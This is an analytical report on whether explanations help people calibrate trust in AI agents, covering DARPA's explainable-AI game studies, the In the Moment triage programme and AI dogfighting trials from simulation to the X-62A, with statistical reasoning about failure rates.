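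Participants' success at predicting the agent's next move varied widely from one decision to the next in all four groups, and Anderson and colleagues found no evidence that any group improved over the session. So people could learn to describe the agent better without learning to predict what it would do, which is the skill an operator needs more.

The reward bars exposed a fault in the agent. It expected large penalties for hitting friendly units even when it was about to attack an enemy, although after training it seemed to attack friends only when it had no other choice. It had learned its estimates while still trying random moves, and they still reflected the damage those moves caused. Eight participants noticed the fault, and all eight had seen the bars. However, most people in the two groups (out of four) that saw the bars missed it.

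The Oregon State team suspected that part of the trouble was the agent, which was "model-free", meaning it had learned a value for each action without learning to predict what would happen next. *From "no clear winner" to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process*, by Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, describes the team's alternative, the Tug of War agent, which is "model-based" because it plans ahead with a search tree. The team asked 22 students to assess an agent. Half saw explanations from the model-based agent and half from a model-free one.

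The researchers counted remarks about the agent's reasoning that drew on the explanations, and found 48 in the model-based group and 20 in the model-free group. Ten of the eleven people in the model-based group made at least one such remark, compared with five of eleven in the model-free group. This suggests that people used the search tree, but the tree also gave them much more to talk about, since the model-free display stopped after a single step. Not every remark showed understanding, since the category for reports of faults also included cases where a participant found the explanation confusing.

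### Finding faults with an army debriefing method

Participants in these studies had to work out how the agent reasoned, and also what method to use to find out. The Oregon State team thought that devising a method was using up participants' attention, so it borrowed the US Army's after-action review. The Army devised this procedure in the mid-1970s to help units learn from exercises by going over what should have happened, what did happen and why.

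In the version for AI, a facilitator describes the game and the agent's objective. At chosen points, the user writes down what he thinks should happen next, watches the agent play, and describes what it did. He uses the explanation to work out why the agent did it, and records what he has learned. In the earliest trial, eleven people did this on index cards at every third decision of a 22-decision game, with explanations the researchers had drawn in advance.

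In a larger experiment, participants who knew strategy games but had no training in AI looked for ten flaws in the agent's reasoning. Everyone saw the same search-tree explanations, but only some followed the review procedure. Those who did filed an average of 13.2 problem reports, compared with 6.3 for the others. They also found significantly more of the ten flaws, and a significantly larger share of their reports were correct.

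Lam and colleagues had shown only that the system's own developers could find faults in such a tree. In this experiment, people without AI training also found some, which matters for a military service that wants its own operators to examine a contractor's product. The experiment tested a way of using the explanations, not the explanations themselves, because every participant had them. Dodge and colleagues concluded that explaining an AI is a kind of teaching, and that a display alone is not enough.

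### An agent with nothing to explain

Teaching users would not have helped with the Amidar agent that Charles River Analytics trained, because the agent had memorized its moves. Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) ran the underlying experiments at two universities and reported them in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In Amidar, the player earns points by travelling along every segment of a grid while five enemies patrol it. The researchers built a copy of the game in which they could change the board. When they marked one segment as already visited, which left the agent slightly less to do, its reward fell by about a factor of ten.

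The researchers also worked out why ordinary testing had missed this. They sort the situations in a game into three groups:

- *On-policy* situations are those the agent meets when it plays as trained.
- *Off-policy* situations are those a different player could reach, but this agent normally doesn't.
- *Unreachable* situations make sense under the rules, but no player could get to them from the usual start.

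The board with one segment filled in at the start is unreachable. For a situation *s*, let *v̂*(*s*) be the reward the agent expects from there on, *v*(*s*) the reward it actually earns, and *v*\*(*s*) the most that any player could earn. An agent does well on a group of situations if, for small margins δ and β,

|*v̂*(*s*) − *v*(*s*)| < δ and *v*\*(*s*) − *v*(*s*) < β

throughout the group. The first condition requires the agent to estimate its prospects accurately, and the second requires it to play nearly as well as possible. (For off-policy and unreachable situations, the full definitions apply the same conditions to each possible action.) Witty and colleagues point out that testing an agent in its training environment covers only on-policy situations, which is the weakest of the three tests.

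They suggest forcing the agent to make a few random moves before letting it continue, or starting it from a position that a human player or another agent has reached. To test unreachable situations, the tester has to edit the simulator. These tests also matter for explanations, because reward bars are only as accurate as the agent's estimates, which may be worst on an unfamiliar board.

Druce and colleagues then tried several learning methods on several games, and all of them had some form of this weakness. In one test, the agents had to balance a pole from starting positions much more varied than those in training. An agent trained with a method called PPO kept the pole up for 500 steps in 92% of tests, and one trained with DQN, the Amidar agent's method, did so in 82%. A third agent, MuZero, which planned by predicting the next 50 steps, was the best of the three at lasting up to 50 steps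 but second best at 500.

The Amidar agent sometimes headed for an enemy and turned into a side street at the last moment. Druce and colleagues compare the agent to an actor who storms out of a room because it is in the script and has no idea what he would do in a different scene. An explanation that attributed the turn to the enemy would have satisfied most users but given them the wrong expectations for any other board.

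### Learning when to use the AI

The Charles River team's last study, which used a small battle in StarCraft II, came closest to measuring calibrated reliance. The player defends a base with two groups of five marines against waves of three enemies, and can control both groups or hand one to an AI. The player scores up to 200 points for surviving marines and up to 100 for the health of a supply building.

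An earlier attempt with a more complex battle had failed because the AI would have needed too many behaviours to explain to a non-expert in the hour available. For the final study, the researchers simplified the game and built in failures, so that the AI did badly in about a third of the waves. Whenever an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines, one rule made the AI stop shooting and walk towards the enemy.

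Participants played alone, then with the AI, and then with the AI again after studying explanations of its actions in recorded games. After the explanations, they understood the AI better, scored higher and made better choices about when to use it. Some used their own marines to lure enemies out of the bottom left so that the AI would keep working. Because the explanations came last, practice may account for part of the improvement, though the team found no significant improvement without explanations.

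These players lowered *b* in the formula without lowering *a* much, which is what an explanation should achieve. But the conditions were unusually favourable. The researchers had planted each fault as a short rule, so a short, true explanation existed, whereas the Amidar agent's failures did not come from such rules. Users also have more to gain from knowing when to switch an AI off if it fails a third of the time.

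The participants also needed a lot of help. They had each played StarCraft II for 50 to 100 hours and had firm ideas about game AI. Some saw a few failures and refused to use the AI again. Others understood a correct explanation but rejected it because no human would fail that way. When the AI simply attacked the nearest enemy, people credited it with tactics or decided that it was "scared of the big enemies". To correct these ideas, the experimenters taught participants to use the display, had them read explanations aloud and discuss them, and showed them contrasting cases of good and bad play.

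Druce and colleagues suggest that a simpler, more predictable AI may make a better team with its user than a more capable AI that is hard to understand. By the formula, if an AI has a *p* of 0.85 and its user rejects 80% of its mistakes and only 2% of its right answers, the team's accuracy is about 0.936 when *h* is 0.75. If a more capable AI has a *p* of 0.92 but its user accepts every answer because he can't tell when it is wrong, the team's accuracy is 0.92.

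Researchers at UC Berkeley tested a system that took advice from users as well as giving them explanations. It increased users' trust more than explanations alone did. But users' advice may be wrong, so researchers still have to check whether taking it reduces the system's mistakes.

### When explanations make people accept mistakes

Outside the programme, *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal and colleagues, 2021) tested explanations with an AI about as accurate as the people using it. Participants judged whether reviews were positive or negative and answered questions from law school admission tests. They did better with the AI than without it, but adding explanations brought no further improvement. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

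This is over-reliance, and the formula shows why it brought no benefit. When *a* and *b* both rise by *d*, accuracy changes by *d*(*p* − *h*), which is close to zero if the person and the AI are about equally accurate. If the person is more accurate than the AI, as an experienced operator might be in an unusual situation, the same increase lowers accuracy.

The wider literature is mixed. In Rong and colleagues' review, about half of the studies that compared explanations with no explanations or random ones found that explanations increased trust. Explanations usually made people feel that they understood a model better, but tests of their actual understanding gave conflicting results. Several studies found that explanations improved decisions, especially when they highlighted the important parts of a text, but others found no effect. In one case, people who saw how a model worked were less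 able to spot its errors.

A count like this is a rough guide, because some studies may have been too small to detect a real benefit, and journals and conferences may prefer positive results. But if explanations reliably produced a large benefit, the results would probably agree more.

A more basic problem, according to Rong and colleagues, is that most experimenters don't check beforehand whether their explanations are faithful to the model. If an unfaithful explanation raises trust, the study has measured a placebo effect. They also describe an "illusion of explanatory depth", people's tendency to overestimate how well they understand a complex system. In one experiment, participants consistently lowered their ratings of their own understanding when asked to apply what they had learned. An evaluator could easily use this by having operators predict a system's behaviour before rating how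 well they understand it.

People's statements about trust also don't reliably predict what they do. Some participants in the studies under review said they trusted a model but didn't follow its suggestions. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) finds the same disagreement in more recent research. Some studies identify trust as a main reason why people delegate work to AI, while others find that it does little to help them rely on AI appropriately. An evaluator can't determine either *a* or *b* from a questionnaire alone.

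### In the Moment

In March 2022 DARPA announced In the Moment, its next large study of trust, which mostly did not examine explanations. The programme is about decisions for which experts do not agree on a right answer. The main example is battlefield triage, where a medic with several casualties must choose whom to treat first. The programme tests whether people are more willing to hand such decisions to an algorithm that decides the way they would. Turek (2024), who managed the programme, defines trust for this purpose as a person's willingness to delegate a difficult decision.

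In 2023, DARPA named Kitware and Parallax Advanced Research to build the algorithms and CACI, a defence contractor, to evaluate them. The evaluators first measure how a medic makes decisions. According to McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, a set of slides by the evaluation team, they look at four attributes:

- whether he takes into account a patient's blame for what happened
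- whether he favours his own unit
- how much weight he gives to his own safety
- whether he searches for more casualties or stays with those he has

Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* describes how an algorithm then imitates him. A language model rates each option on the attributes, and the software uses simple arithmetic to pick the option closest to the medic's profile. In an invented example, a medic scores 0.2 for favouring his own unit. The language model rates "treat the comrade first" at 0.9 and "treat the stranger first" at 0.3, so the software chooses the stranger. The language model also writes reasons for its ratings, which Kitware presents as a way to build trust. The slides report no test of whether those reasons affected anyone's decision.

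The evaluators recruited 75 people from the Virginia Air National Guard and the Army's 25th Infantry Division, most of them combat medics, and reported results for 64. Participants saw sets of decisions that matched their own profiles to different degrees and rated how much they trusted whoever had made them. Closer matches got higher ratings, but the correlation was only 0.22 for a single attribute and 0.23 for several together. Squaring those correlations suggests that the closeness of the match accounted for about 5% of the variation in trust.

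The choices were more lopsided, with participants picking an aligned AI over an ordinary one 85% of the time when they had to choose between the two. Kitware also gives 85% as the goal for the programme's second phase, which began in April 2025 and raised the target from 60%. But medics couldn't answer that they would rather decide for themselves, so the 85% figure shows which AI they preferred, not how often they would delegate in the field.

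British medics took part in a similar trial at Colchester and Brize Norton in October 2025. Dstl, the UK defence ministry's research laboratory, described it in a March 2026 notice, *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*. The medics made triage decisions at a desk and in virtual reality, then reviewed the decisions of another "medic" and decided whether they would delegate to that medic. They learned only afterwards that it was an AI. Hiding this kept their opinions about AI out of the experiment, but medics in a war would know they were delegating to an AI. Dstl did not report any results in the notice.

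The team-accuracy formula doesn't apply here, because the AI's *p* is undefined when there is no agreed right answer. Alignment is a sensible substitute for accuracy where good medics differ on values, but it can't show that the values are acceptable. An AI that copied a medic's bias towards his own unit would count as well aligned. Triage also includes many questions that do have right answers, such as whether a wound needs a tourniquet, and a medic who likes an AI's priorities may stop checking its answers to them.

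This matters more now that Kitware describes the second phase as working towards "human-off-the-loop" delegation in triage and cyber security. A person who has fully delegated a decision accepts right and wrong answers alike, so *a* and *b* in the formula are both 1 and the result is exactly as good as the AI. DARPA's *In the Moment* lists among the programme's goals a theory that predicts when people will delegate. Such a theory would help designers build systems that soldiers will accept, but someone else would have to establish whether soldiers should accept them.

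### From gamers to operators in combat

Experiments with students, gamers and online workers are good for comparing displays because they are cheap enough to include hundreds of people, and in a game the researcher can replay the same situation for everyone. A serious failure in these experiments is also informative, because if someone can't learn to predict a simple agent from its reward bars in two quiet hours, a soldier under fire is unlikely to do it. Gamers brought false ideas to the StarCraft II study, and military operators would probably do the same with a new system, since they also come with habits from older ones.

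Explanations that help one group of users may not help another. Rong and colleagues cite a study in which explanations improved novices' performance but lowered experts', and they advise researchers to recruit people with the same background as the eventual users. Experts are hard to recruit, however. One medical study in their review had fourteen professionals, and another had five radiologists. DARPA's In the Moment program had a larger group of 64 military medical staff, but they judged another decision-maker's choices and had no explanations to compare.

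The experiments also gave people more time than they might have in combat. In the 4-Towers experiment, they had twelve minutes for the first decision and eight for each of the others. The Charles River team judged its agents too complex to explain in real time, so players studied the explanations after a game. An operator could use explanations this way in training, mission planning or a debriefing. These results do not show that an explanation would help an operator in the few seconds before a missile arrives.

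An experiment's realism can change its result even when participants face no danger. Rong and colleagues describe a self-driving car study in which explanations raised people's trust when the driving was simulated but not when they watched footage of real roads. The Oregon State students received $20 regardless of what the agent did, and they didn't have to answer to a commanding officer for its mistakes.

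The hardest condition to reproduce in an experiment is how rarely a good system fails. Estimating *b* to within ten percentage points takes about 100 of the AI's mistakes. To see that many, participants must judge about 10,000 outputs if the AI is wrong once in 100 times, and about 100,000 if it is wrong once in 1,000 times. Researchers avoid this by using an AI that fails often, as Charles River did. But people who see a failure every few minutes keep looking for the next one, while an operator whose system has not failed for months may have stopped checking and will probably accept more of its mistakes than the experiments suggest.

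## Air combat in simulation and in flight

A simulator can produce the failures that experiments with users lack, because engineers can run thousands of fights and crash as many aircraft as they need. DARPA's work on AI pilots started in simulation in 2019. AI agents were flying a real jet about three years later, and by 2026 they were flying standard F-16s fitted with a conversion kit. Flight tests were more realistic than simulations but much rarer, so we can calculate an AI pilot's failure rate fairly precisely for simulated fights, but only very roughly for those flown in real aircraft.

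### The AlphaDogfight Trials

A dogfight is a fight between aircraft close enough for the pilots to see each other. ACE began with dogfighting because pilots must master the basic manoeuvres of close combat before they move on to harder missions, as Pope, Ide and colleagues explain in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021). Before ACE put an AI in the air, DARPA held the AlphaDogfight Trials, a competition to test whether an AI could learn to dogfight. The same team built Lockheed Martin's entry.

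The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) built the simulator and ran the events, which DeMay, White and colleagues (2022) describe in *AlphaDogfight Trials*. Eight teams started work at the end of September 2019: Aurora Flight Sciences, EpiSci, the Georgia Tech Research Institute (GTRI), Heron Systems, Lockheed Martin, Perspecta Labs, PhysicsAI and SoarTech. APL gave them practice opponents of increasing skill. The simplest, "Zombie", flew straight and level at a fixed speed. Scripted opponents could recognize the state of the fight and choose a prepared response, such as slowing sharply to make a pursuer overshoot. The best, "AlphaMav0", had learned by fighting earlier copies of itself.

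The simulator used JSBSim, a free model of the physics of flight, to work out how an F-16 would respond to its controls. Fifty times a second, each agent set its stick, rudder and throttle. The gun fired no bullets. Instead, an aircraft did damage whenever its opponent was inside a cone two degrees wide, between 500 and 3,000 feet in front of its nose. At a distance of *d* feet, the damage per second was

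(3000 − *d*) / 2500

which is 1 at 500 feet, 0.5 at 1,750 feet and nothing at 3,000. Even at its far end the cone is only about 105 feet across, so the agents had to aim very precisely. An aircraft lost if its health ran out or if it dropped below 1,000 feet, and a fight with no winner after 300 seconds was a draw.

In the final event, on 18–20 August 2020, Heron's agent beat Aurora's 17 to 2 in one semi-final, and Lockheed Martin's beat PhysicsAI's 13 to 2 in the other. Heron's agent beat Lockheed Martin's 16 to 4 in the final. It then won all five fights against an F-16 pilot with the call sign "Banger", who flew with a virtual reality headset. He had more than 2,000 hours in the aircraft and had graduated from the Air Force's F-16 Weapons Instructor Course. Pope and colleagues report that their agent, the runner-up, also beat a graduate of the course 5–0.

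Five wins in a row are limited evidence of how often the agent would win, because an agent that wins only 55% of its fights would still win five in a row about once in 20 attempts. Heron's agent was beatable, having lost four fights to Lockheed Martin's earlier the same day. The five fights also weren't independent, because Banger was learning. He lasted longer in each round, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial*, though he never hit the AI's aircraft.

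### Conditions that favoured the AI

The simulator gave each agent the exact position, speed, attitude and health of its opponent, with no sensor noise. Aviation Today (2020) reported that an Air Force weapons school graduate who co-hosted the event called the agent's targeting "superhuman". But perfect information about both aircraft never exists in a real fight. APL designed the pilot's display to give him matching information, but he had to read symbols in a headset and judge where to point, while the agent could calculate its next move directly from the coordinates.

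The simulation also rewarded flying that a real pilot would avoid. Air Force training rules prohibit pilots from passing within 500 feet of each other and limit the angle at which they may fire the gun. Heron's agent didn't have to follow these rules, but Banger at first followed them out of habit. The agent won largely by shooting head-on as the two aircraft first met. According to Pope and colleagues, an aircraft in the simulator could lose only through gunfire or low altitude, so the agent faced no penalty for near-collisions.

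The agent could also react faster than a person. The simulator accepted a command at most once every 20 milliseconds, while a person takes around 200 milliseconds to react to something they see. Air & Space Forces Magazine exaggerated when it put the agent's adjustments at the "nanosecond level".

It is harder to tell which side other conditions favored. The gun worked like a laser beam, as Fortune (2020) noted, so neither side had to allow for a bullet's flight time, which probably helped whichever side aimed better. GTRI, one of the losing teams, noted that fighter pilots don't usually train in virtual reality. But Banger was sitting in a chair and didn't feel the forces of a hard turn, which would have tired him in a real aircraft but not the software. The agent still had to stay within the F-16's limits.

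Dan Javorsek, who managed the programme, said that the results came with "plenty of caveats and disclaimers" and that pilots never trust simulation alone. He estimated that even a perfect system would need about ten years to reach a combat fighter. DeMay and colleagues confidently conclude that an AI could learn close air combat, but concede that perfect information was unrealistic. That seems fair, since the trials showed that several teams could teach an agent to manoeuvre and shoot in less than a year, but didn't test agents that had to find their opponents first.

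### How the runner-up learned

Lockheed Martin trained its agent, PHANG-MAN, by reinforcement learning. The simulator rewarded damage to the opponent, but an untrained agent steering at random almost never gets its opponent inside the two-degree cone needed to do damage, so it would receive no reward and learn nothing. The engineers solved this by adding smaller rewards for intermediate steps, such as getting behind the opponent. This technique is called reward shaping.

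They also divided the job among three low-level policies, each a neural network that turns the situation into control movements.

| Policy | What its reward encourages |
|---|---|
| Control zone | Getting behind the opponent and staying where he cannot shake the agent off |
| Aggressive shooter | Close shots that do the most damage, even if they leave the agent open to a counter-attack |
| Conservative shooter | Keeping a firing position at any range, even for little damage |

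The difference between them lies mostly in how their rewards treat two angles. Let *θ* be the angle between the agent's nose and the opponent, and *φ* the angle between the opponent's tail and the agent, each divided by 180 degrees so that it runs from 0 to 1. The control zone policy received a position reward of

(*θ* − 2) · *S*(*φ*) − *θ* + 1

where *S* is a smooth switch, close to 0 when the agent is behind its opponent and close to 1 when it is in front. Behind the opponent, the reward is about 1 − *θ*, so the agent gets the full point for aiming straight at him. In front of the opponent, it is about −1 wherever the agent points. This policy therefore learned to get out of the opponent's way and then in behind him. Fighter pilots helped to design its reward.

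The two shooter policies received −*θ*^(4/9) instead, which doesn't depend on *φ*, so they learned to attack from any side, including head-on. Because of the exponent, an agent still gains noticeably from better aim when it is nearly on target. An agent pointing 18 degrees off target has a *θ* of 0.1 and a penalty of 0.36, and at 1.8 degrees off the penalty is still 0.13. All three policies also had a penalty for flying low, which rose steeply at around 1,300 feet, before the agent reached the 1,000-foot limit.

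A selector, which is another network, chooses ten times a second which of the three policies will fly. The engineers trained the policies first, froze them, and then trained the selector to win fights with them. Each policy took up to a month to reach its best performance, and the selector took up to a week. The agent first trained against easy scripted opponents. Once it was winning more than half its fights, it faced earlier versions of itself and imitations of the other teams' agents, and it fought more often against the opponents that were hardest for it to beat.

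This arrangement gives engineers a rough explanation of each fight, because they can plot which policy was in control at each moment. Pope and colleagues found that the selector used a different mix of policies against an opponent moving at random than against a copy of itself. The plot is faithful to what happened, since the chosen policy flew the aircraft, but it doesn't show why the selector chose that policy. A pilot who saw "aggressive shooter" on a display would also need to know what that policy was likely to do next.

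The team tested 13 versions of the agent against three of its own earlier agents and policies. The version it entered won 191 of 300 fights, lost 57 and drew 52. Its loss rate was 19%, plus or minus about 4.5 percentage points, a far more precise estimate than five fights against a pilot can give. However, the rate applies only to those three opponents in that simulator, and it may be slightly too low because the team picked this version for doing best in these same fights.

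Even in simulation, the results depended on the hardware. When the team ran an identical agent on a different type of graphics processor, the network's outputs changed by about one part in a million. Because the agent made 50 decisions a second, these differences accumulated until the aircraft flew a different path, which turned some wins into losses and some losses into wins. Pope and colleagues suspected, but had not confirmed, that the processors rounded numbers differently. They dealt with the problem by cutting the network's inputs to six decimal places and its commands to two.

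Such flips might cancel out and leave the overall win rate unchanged, but an engineer would have to check whether they do. A real sensor also introduces errors much larger than one in a million. The team planned to add imperfect information to its simulator before trying to fly a real aircraft.

### From the simulator to the X-62A

ACE was supposed to move on to small drones and then full-sized jets. DARPA skipped the drones because it could use the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that the Air Force Test Pilot School flies at Edwards Air Force Base in California. The X-62A's computers can make it handle like other aircraft, and an upgrade let AI agents fly it. Skipping the drones saved a year or more, according to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023).

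The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) counted 12 X-62A flights between 1 and 16 December 2022, shared between ACE and one of its own programmes. The ACE agents, from EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and APL, fought at close range. AFRL's agents fought one opponent at a time beyond visual range. The opponents were simulated. Engineers could switch from one team's agent to another's in minutes.

Ryan Hefron, who managed ACE by then, reported no major issues but "some differences" from the simulated results. DARPA did not specify the differences. The simulator only approximates an F-16 and its surroundings, so the causes could have included turbulence or a slower response to the controls. Hefron treated the differences as normal for a first flight. In April 2024 he still described gaps between simulated and real tests, according to Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored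 dogfight*.

In September 2023 the X-62A fought a real F-16 with a human pilot. DARPA claims in *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) that these tests were the first of their kind in the air. Kohler (2024) reports in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that the team began with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to nose-to-nose attacks in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they would have covered the remaining distance in 1.1 seconds.

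Two safety pilots sat in the X-62A and could disconnect the AI. At the aircraft's speed, they would have had about a second to notice and respond to a mistake, so they could not be the only protection. The team also wrote safety algorithms for the AI pilot, which are related to the run-time monitors that can take over from a learned component near a limit.

Officials refused to say who won, citing national security. Hefron said the agents "performed well" and that the purpose was to show that the team could test AI agents safely in air combat. The public record therefore gives some evidence about whether the AI could fly safely near another aircraft, but almost none about whether it could beat a human pilot in the air.

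The flights also kept some of the advantages the agent had in the simulator. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by an Air Force experimental test pilot, reports that the X-62A had no real-world sensors connected to its AI and had not faced uncooperative opponents. If so, the agent presumably got the other F-16's position from a data link or a similar source, so the human pilot could not hide and the agent did not yet have to find its opponent.

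### What 21 clean flights can show

The team made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023. Kohler reports that pilots never had to activate the safety switch "during the dogfights", which Kohler describes as fights against crewed F-16s. That excludes at least the December flights, when the opponents were simulated. A failure rate calculated over all 21 flights would therefore include flights that Kohler's statement may not cover.

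Suppose first that all 21 flights passed without an intervention. Turning round the earlier calculation for 3,000 sorties gives a 95% upper bound on *p*, the highest chance of an intervention per flight that *n* clean flights leave plausible:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For more than about 20 flights, this is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. With 21 flights, the bound is 13%, so the record would be compatible with a pilot having to intervene on one flight in eight.

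| Clean trials in a row | Highest failure rate still compatible with them, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 7 | 35% |
| 21 | 13% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If the statement about the safety switch covered only, say, seven flights, the bound would be 35%. After a single intervention, showing a rate below one in 1,000 would take about 4,700 flights instead of 3,000.

All these figures assume that the flights were independent and alike, but they were not. The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over the 21 flights. James Valpiani, then commandant of the Test Pilot School, said that engineers could upload changes while the aircraft waited to take off and switch between versions of an agent in the air.

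Changing the agent between flights helped development, but it makes the flights' results hard to combine. On the strictest view, each version has to be judged on its own flights, and a single clean flight only rules out an intervention rate above 95%. That limit is too high if most changes didn't affect the agent's behaviour, while the 13% figure is too low if some did. Without a public list of what each change affected, nobody outside the programme can say where between the two the right figure lies.

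Counting fights instead of flights would lower the bound, since the team flew several fights per flight. Five fights on each of 21 flights would give 105 trials, which would put the bound at 2.8%. But fights on the same afternoon share an aircraft, the weather and often the software, so a fault that was absent from the first was probably absent from the others too. The 105 fights would therefore provide less evidence than 105 independent trials.

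Counting how often safety pilots used their switch can also miss an agent's failures. A pilot might not intervene in a poor tactical decision that would have lost a real fight. AFRL also credits a "safety trip system" on the X-62A with letting engineers fly updated agents within hours. If that system disconnected an agent by itself, the count would not include it. DARPA claims in a video that the aircraft never violated human norms for safe flight, according to Breaking Defense's *In a 'world first,' DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet*. Compliance with those norms would be a more useful measure if DARPA published them and the flight data.

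More simulation can't fill this gap directly, because some failures have causes that the simulator leaves out and so appear only in the air. Three thousand clean simulated fights would put the rate of failures that a simulator can reveal below 0.1%, but with 21 clean flights the other failures could still occur on 13% of flights, so the possible total would be hardly any lower.

Engineers can compare the aircraft's recorded path with the simulator's prediction at thousands of moments in each flight, and AFRL gives this comparison as a reason for flying the agents. If the two match closely through many hard turns, engineers can reasonably rely on simulated fights that involve similar turns. A close match doesn't show that the simulator is accurate in conditions the flights didn't include, such as a jammed radar.

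Regulators have not settled how much evidence would be enough for certification. In April 2024, Valpiani said there was no way to certify a machine-learning-controlled aircraft for flight. The X-62A could fly because it was an experiment with pilots aboard.

### Measuring a pilot's trust

ACE's managers judged trust first by pilots' opinions and later by the agent's behaviour. In 2020, Javorsek said he would count the AlphaDogfight Trials a success if they convinced just a couple of pilots. In 2024, Valpiani said that trust in ACE depended on whether the agent achieved its objectives while following human pilots' norms.

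The programme's researchers tried to connect the two. SoarTech, one of the AlphaDogfight teams, led the first phase of this work, according to Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human*. Taylor (2022), in *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy*, a set of SoarTech slides on dogfighting, borrows a method from two Japanese researchers that uses three probabilities. *P*(auto) is the chance that the autonomy will succeed at a task, *P*(man) is the chance that the pilot will succeed by hand, and *P*(trust) is the pilot's own estimate of *P*(auto). The pilot over-trusts the autonomy if

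*P*(trust) > *P*(man) > *P*(auto)

and under-trusts it if

*P*(trust) < *P*(man) < *P*(auto)

In an invented example, an agent wins 80% of fights it starts from an attacking position but only 40% of those it starts on the defensive. The pilot would win 60% of either kind but believes the agent would win 70%, so he leaves it in control in both. He over-trusts it in the fights it starts on the defensive, which he would win more often himself.

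This test catches only errors that lead to the wrong choice of who should fly. Suppose the agent wins 70% of fights and the pilot would win 60%, but the pilot believes the agent wins 95%. His trust passes the test because he should hand over control either way. But a pilot who expects the agent to lose one fight in 20 will probably watch it less closely than one who expects it to lose six in 20.

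Estimating the probabilities in flight is difficult. Taylor suggests judging *P*(trust) from heart rate, skin conductance, eye movements and whether the pilot takes back control, but a fast heart rate in a hard turn may be unrelated to trust. For *P*(auto), software separate from the agent would look at how the agent had performed in similar situations.

SoarTech then tried to adjust pilots' trust with three signals on a virtual headset display. The first showed whether the agent assessed its position as offensive, neutral or defensive. The second gave its chance of winning in the next 30 seconds as a percentage, and the third warned of hard manoeuvres. Pilots found the first useful, though some wanted to see it only when the agent was on the defensive. The chance of winning was hard to compute reliably, and the warning wasn't fully working when the pilots tried it. The agents reassessed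 the fight several times a second, too fast for a pilot to read, so the display had to update more slowly.

These signals explain the agent's behaviour in a limited way, by showing the pilot how it assesses the fight and what it will do next. They suit a cockpit better than the Explainable AI programme's saliency maps and search trees, which took users minutes to study. Taylor's early findings show that pilots liked one of the signals, but not that it improved their decisions about when to take control.

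Researchers also measured trust in the air, using two-seat L-29 jet trainers with cockpit sensors at the University of Iowa. In one experiment, nine pilots managed a mission while monitoring an agent in a dogfight. The researchers recorded where the pilots looked, how hard they were working and whether they disengaged the autonomy. These measures agreed with the pilots' own reports, but the researchers had yet to work out whether the pilots' trust was too high, too low or about right. *Measuring Perceived Agent Appropriateness in a Live-Flight Human-Autonomy Teaming Scenario* (2024) describes a smaller test in which six Test Pilot School students rated an agent's behaviour, and their ratings varied with the difficulty of the agent's opponent.

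The agent did not always control the aircraft in these experiments. In the 2024 test, a human pilot followed its directions. In research partly funded by ACE, Smith and Schnell simulated the agent's control of the aircraft during live manoeuvres (*Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, 2026). Pilots had to monitor the agent while doing other combat tasks. A system that helped them divide their attention improved their performance on those other tasks, raised their trust and reduced their mental workload.

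Better performance with less effort is a benefit. But a human imitating an agent may not fail in the ways a learned agent does, so the experiment can't show whether a real agent would deserve the extra trust. A more demanding experiment would give the agent real faults and count how many the pilots caught. It would also need more pilots, because even if all nine pilots in a study caught a fault, the same calculation as before shows that up to 28% of pilots in general might miss it.

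DARPA held a larger trust event in simulators in January 2023 and planned flights in the X-62A later that year to calibrate pilots' trust. When DARPA announced the flights, it gave no results from the simulator event.

### VENOM, AIR and combat beyond visual range

The X-62A is a single, heavily modified aircraft, which limits how much testing it can support. The Air Force and DARPA therefore started the Viper Experimentation and Next-generation Operations Model (VENOM), which converts standard F-16s. DARPA (2026) describes a kit that automates the flight controls and sensors without changing the jet's core software. Connecting the sensors matters as much as adding aircraft, because an agent can now begin to rely on what a real F-16 detects.

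A fleet also allows more trials, though not necessarily enough. If six converted F-16s each flew three useful sorties a week with the same software, they would need more than three years to fly 3,000 sorties. A developer would not want to leave a learning system unchanged for that long. The fleet is more likely to expose common faults quickly than to prove that serious ones are rare. DARPA's July announcement does not give the number of flights or interventions.

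The flights support AIR, ACE's successor, which deals with combat beyond visual range. AFRL's agents had already fought at long range on the X-62A in 2022, but against a single simulated opponent. AIR is meant to use several agents at once, with incomplete information and in changing conditions, according to *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning*.

Long-range air combat is a harder problem than the one Heron's agent solved in the AlphaDogfight Trials, where an agent knew exactly where its only opponent was. At long range, an agent has to work from radar tracks, which contain errors and may disappear, and an enemy can create false ones. A missile may take a minute or more to reach its target, so the agent waits much longer to learn whether a decision was good, which makes learning from rewards harder. A battle of four aircraft against four also has 16 pairs of opponents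 instead of one, and each agent must avoid wasting missiles on a target that a teammate has already attacked.

Long range also changes the safety pilot's job. In a dogfight, an experienced pilot can look out of the window and tell whether the AI is flying sensibly. Beyond visual range, a turn away from the enemy might be a good way to avoid a missile or a response to a false radar track, and the pilot may have only the same sensor data as the agent to judge by. The pilot has more time to decide than in a nose-to-nose attack, so an explanation could help more, especially if it showed which track the agent was responding to.

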